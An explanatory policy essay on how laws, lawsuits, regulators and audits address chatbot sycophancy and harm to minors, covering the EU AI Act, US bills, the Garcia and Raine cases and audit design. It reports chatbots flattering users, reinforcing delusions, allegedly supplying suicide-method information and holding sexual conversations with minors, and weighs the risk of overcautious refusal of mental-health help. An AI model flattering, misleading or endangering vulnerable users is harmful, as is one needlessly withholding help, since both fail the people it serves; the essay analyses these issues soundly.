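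The European Union's AI Act covers all chatbots, not only companion chatbots. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Most ChatGPT users already know this, so the duty does little about sycophancy. A separate ban on manipulative techniques could apply to a companion chatbot that exploits a lonely user, but only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

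The US Congress has considered several bills. Ambrose reports that in June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes rules on chatbots and a duty for online services to prevent harm to minors. The GUARD Act, which would ban minors from AI companions, passed a Senate committee unanimously in April. The CHATBOT Act, which would require family accounts with time and memory limits for children under 13, had advanced out of the Senate Commerce Committee by August, according to ITIF (2026).

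In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would replace many of those laws, but not the ones on child safety. Adam's Law therefore looks less likely to be replaced than Article 47, which protects adults too. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to obey both.

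### What the lawsuits have settled

Lawsuits look at what happened to a person, so they could reward companies for results in a way that a required notice can't. The main cases involve both companion and general-purpose chatbots:

- **Garcia v. Character Technologies.** Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.
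- **Raine v. OpenAI.** Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son information about the suicide method he used. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* describes it as the first lawsuit to accuse OpenAI of wrongful death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it.
- **Cases about delusions.** Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three came from users who said ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions. A month later, the estate of a woman killed by her 56-year-old son sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The son also killed himself, after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

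The Florida ruling mattered because it let a family argue that Character.AI's chatbot was a defective product. It doesn't establish that the chatbot was defective, and it doesn't bind other courts. The settlement may have compensated the family, but other developers can't learn which safeguards would have been enough from it.

Whether the threat of lawsuits changes a company's behaviour depends on how much the lawsuits would cost. The company in the earlier example would lose $48 million a year by making its model franker. If the flattering version led to ten extra lawsuits a year at an average cost of $3 million each, they would cost $30 million, and the company would still make more money by keeping that version. With 20 extra lawsuits, the cost would be $60 million, and the company would make more money with the franker model.

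The cost could be much larger than that. In August 2026, Meta settled claims that it had designed its social media to addict children. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* puts the maximum payment at $18 billion, and Mondaq puts it at $17.1 billion. The states had sued three years earlier, in 2023, so a company can profit from a harmful design for years before it pays.

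Liability works worst for the mildest and most common harm. Nobody will sue a developer over a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise to their sister, and they probably wouldn't notice the effect. If courts become stricter, companies will have a strong reason to prevent deaths, but little more reason than before to give fair advice about a quarrel.

### Questions from attorneys general and the FTC

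Regulators can demand information before anyone has proved harm. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC opened the inquiry as a study, without accusing the companies of breaking the law. The inquiry could show whether companies earn more when their chatbots are more agreeable, which outside researchers can't determine.

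In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter, warning developers that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might break existing state laws. They asked for outside audits for such outputs, with auditors free to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

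The letter is not legally binding, but those who wrote it can sue. Their demand that auditors be free to publish is particularly valuable, because a company that controls publication can withhold the results of tests it fails.

### How to audit for sycophancy

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to be able to require similar audits before release, using measures like their own. An auditor would give the model thousands of personal questions and count how often it endorsed what the user had done. The audit would measure the chatbot's behaviour, so a company couldn't pass just by adding a warning banner.

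But a badly designed audit could reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the auditor uses only conflicts in which the user was at fault, as in the team's Reddit test. Model A sides with the user in 50% of them, while model B condemns every user and scores a perfect 0%. Now the auditor adds an equal number of conflicts in which the user was in the right. Model A sides with the user in 95% of these, and model B in none. Their shares of correct verdicts are:

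Model A: (50% + 95%) / 2 = 72.5%

Model B: (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

Model B looked much better on the first test, but it is no more accurate than a coin flip. It would also tell a woman whose husband screams at her that she was to blame. An audit therefore needs conflicts where the user is at fault, conflicts where the user isn't, and some where the right response is to ask a question. The auditor should keep the examples secret so that companies can't train on them, and use several graders, because one company's model may give the same reply a much lower score than another's.

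Regulators could also ask for a trial comparing the old model with the new one, because even a fair audit of replies doesn't show what happens to users. The live experiment in *Science* needed only 800 people, so a large company could afford a similar trial. It would be impractical for every minor update, but reasonable for a new flagship model.

Adam's Law requires much less. An earlier draft from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defined the audit as an assessment of a company's internal controls, processes and systems. Such an audit might confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing flattery without checking whether its chatbot flatters children less.

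The timing is also a problem. For existing chatbots, the first audits aren't due until January 2029. After that, companies need one every two years and before any substantial change that a risk assessment finds would increase the risk to children. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update within a week in April 2025. It had expected the update's effect to be subtle, so its own risk assessment might not have triggered an audit. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to submit or publish summaries of their audits until 2032, an exemption that would almost certainly have covered Character.AI.

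### Should companies owe their users a duty of care?

A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, without specifying which steps. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes a related proposal, a duty of loyalty, which would bar companies from making users emotionally dependent and would address sycophancy. Such duties can cover harms that legislators didn't foresee. They also make it harder for a company to defend itself by pointing to a warning banner it knew didn't work.

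Ambrose objects that "harm" is too vague, and that companies afraid of being sued might remove helpful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, for minors and perhaps for everyone. The objection is serious because the easiest way to avoid giving bad advice about mental health is to give none, and people who have nobody else to ask would lose the most. Legislators could reduce the risk by counting a refusal to help as a possible breach of the duty, and by protecting companies that score well on an independent test. Without such a test, a court may have to judge a company by its paperwork.

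It is also unclear whether the duty should extend to reporting danger or abuse. Axios describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT didn't encourage her to kill herself, but it didn't tell anyone she was in danger, which a human therapist would have had to do. Ambrose suggests that companions acting as teachers, therapists or nurses should have to report abuse as those professionals do. Such a duty could save some people, but others would stop confiding in the chatbot. A person would also have to review each case, because many alerts are false.

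Some legislators have tried to make companies guarantee how their chatbots behave with minors. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Connecticut's new law comes close to this standard. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

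No developer can promise that a language model will never fail. If a chatbot handles 99.9% of a million risky conversations well, it still fails in 1,000. A rule that allows no failures is a ban in practice, and it gives a company no credit for cutting failures from 10,000 to 1,000. Regulators could instead set a maximum failure rate on an independent test and lower it as models improve, which would give companies a reason to keep reducing failures. Politicians may find it hard to defend any rate above zero when the failures involve children.

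### Is a patchwork of laws so bad?

Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that makes compliance difficult without protecting children. The twelve state laws do differ in scope. Five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only chatbots that have human-like features and form a lasting relationship with the user. Washington state's law protects all users from a chatbot that claims to be human, whereas several others protect only minors.

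A large company can handle many of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. This is harder for a small company that can't afford lawyers in a dozen states, and it doesn't work when a strict rule makes the product less safe. New York's limits on what a chatbot may retain about a minor, for instance, could stop OpenAI from carrying signs of suicide risk from one conversation to the next.

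Ambrose's case against regulating sycophancy is weaker. She cites Anthropic as finding that only 9% of Claude's answers are sycophantic, but Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. She also proposes letting parents decide how sycophantic their children's chatbots may be. This respects differences between families, but it does nothing for adults or for children whose parents never open the settings.

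A federal law could replace the patchwork of state laws, but it would be useful only if it required something that works. If Congress overrode the state laws and required a reminder every three hours, companies would save money and users would gain almost nothing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also worries about a patchwork, but he wants federal rules on transparency and on auditing how well companies' safety practices work. He told Transformer, in *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, that risks to children should be part of that larger framework.

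Researchers can also compare states with different laws to learn which rules work. When Oregon's law takes effect in 2027, they could run the test by Nepal and colleagues on the finished apps, both there and in a state without such a rule, to see whether chatbots respond better in Oregon to people who refuse help. If companies introduce Oregon's safeguards everywhere, the results from the two states will look the same, and researchers will have to compare them with results from before the law took effect.
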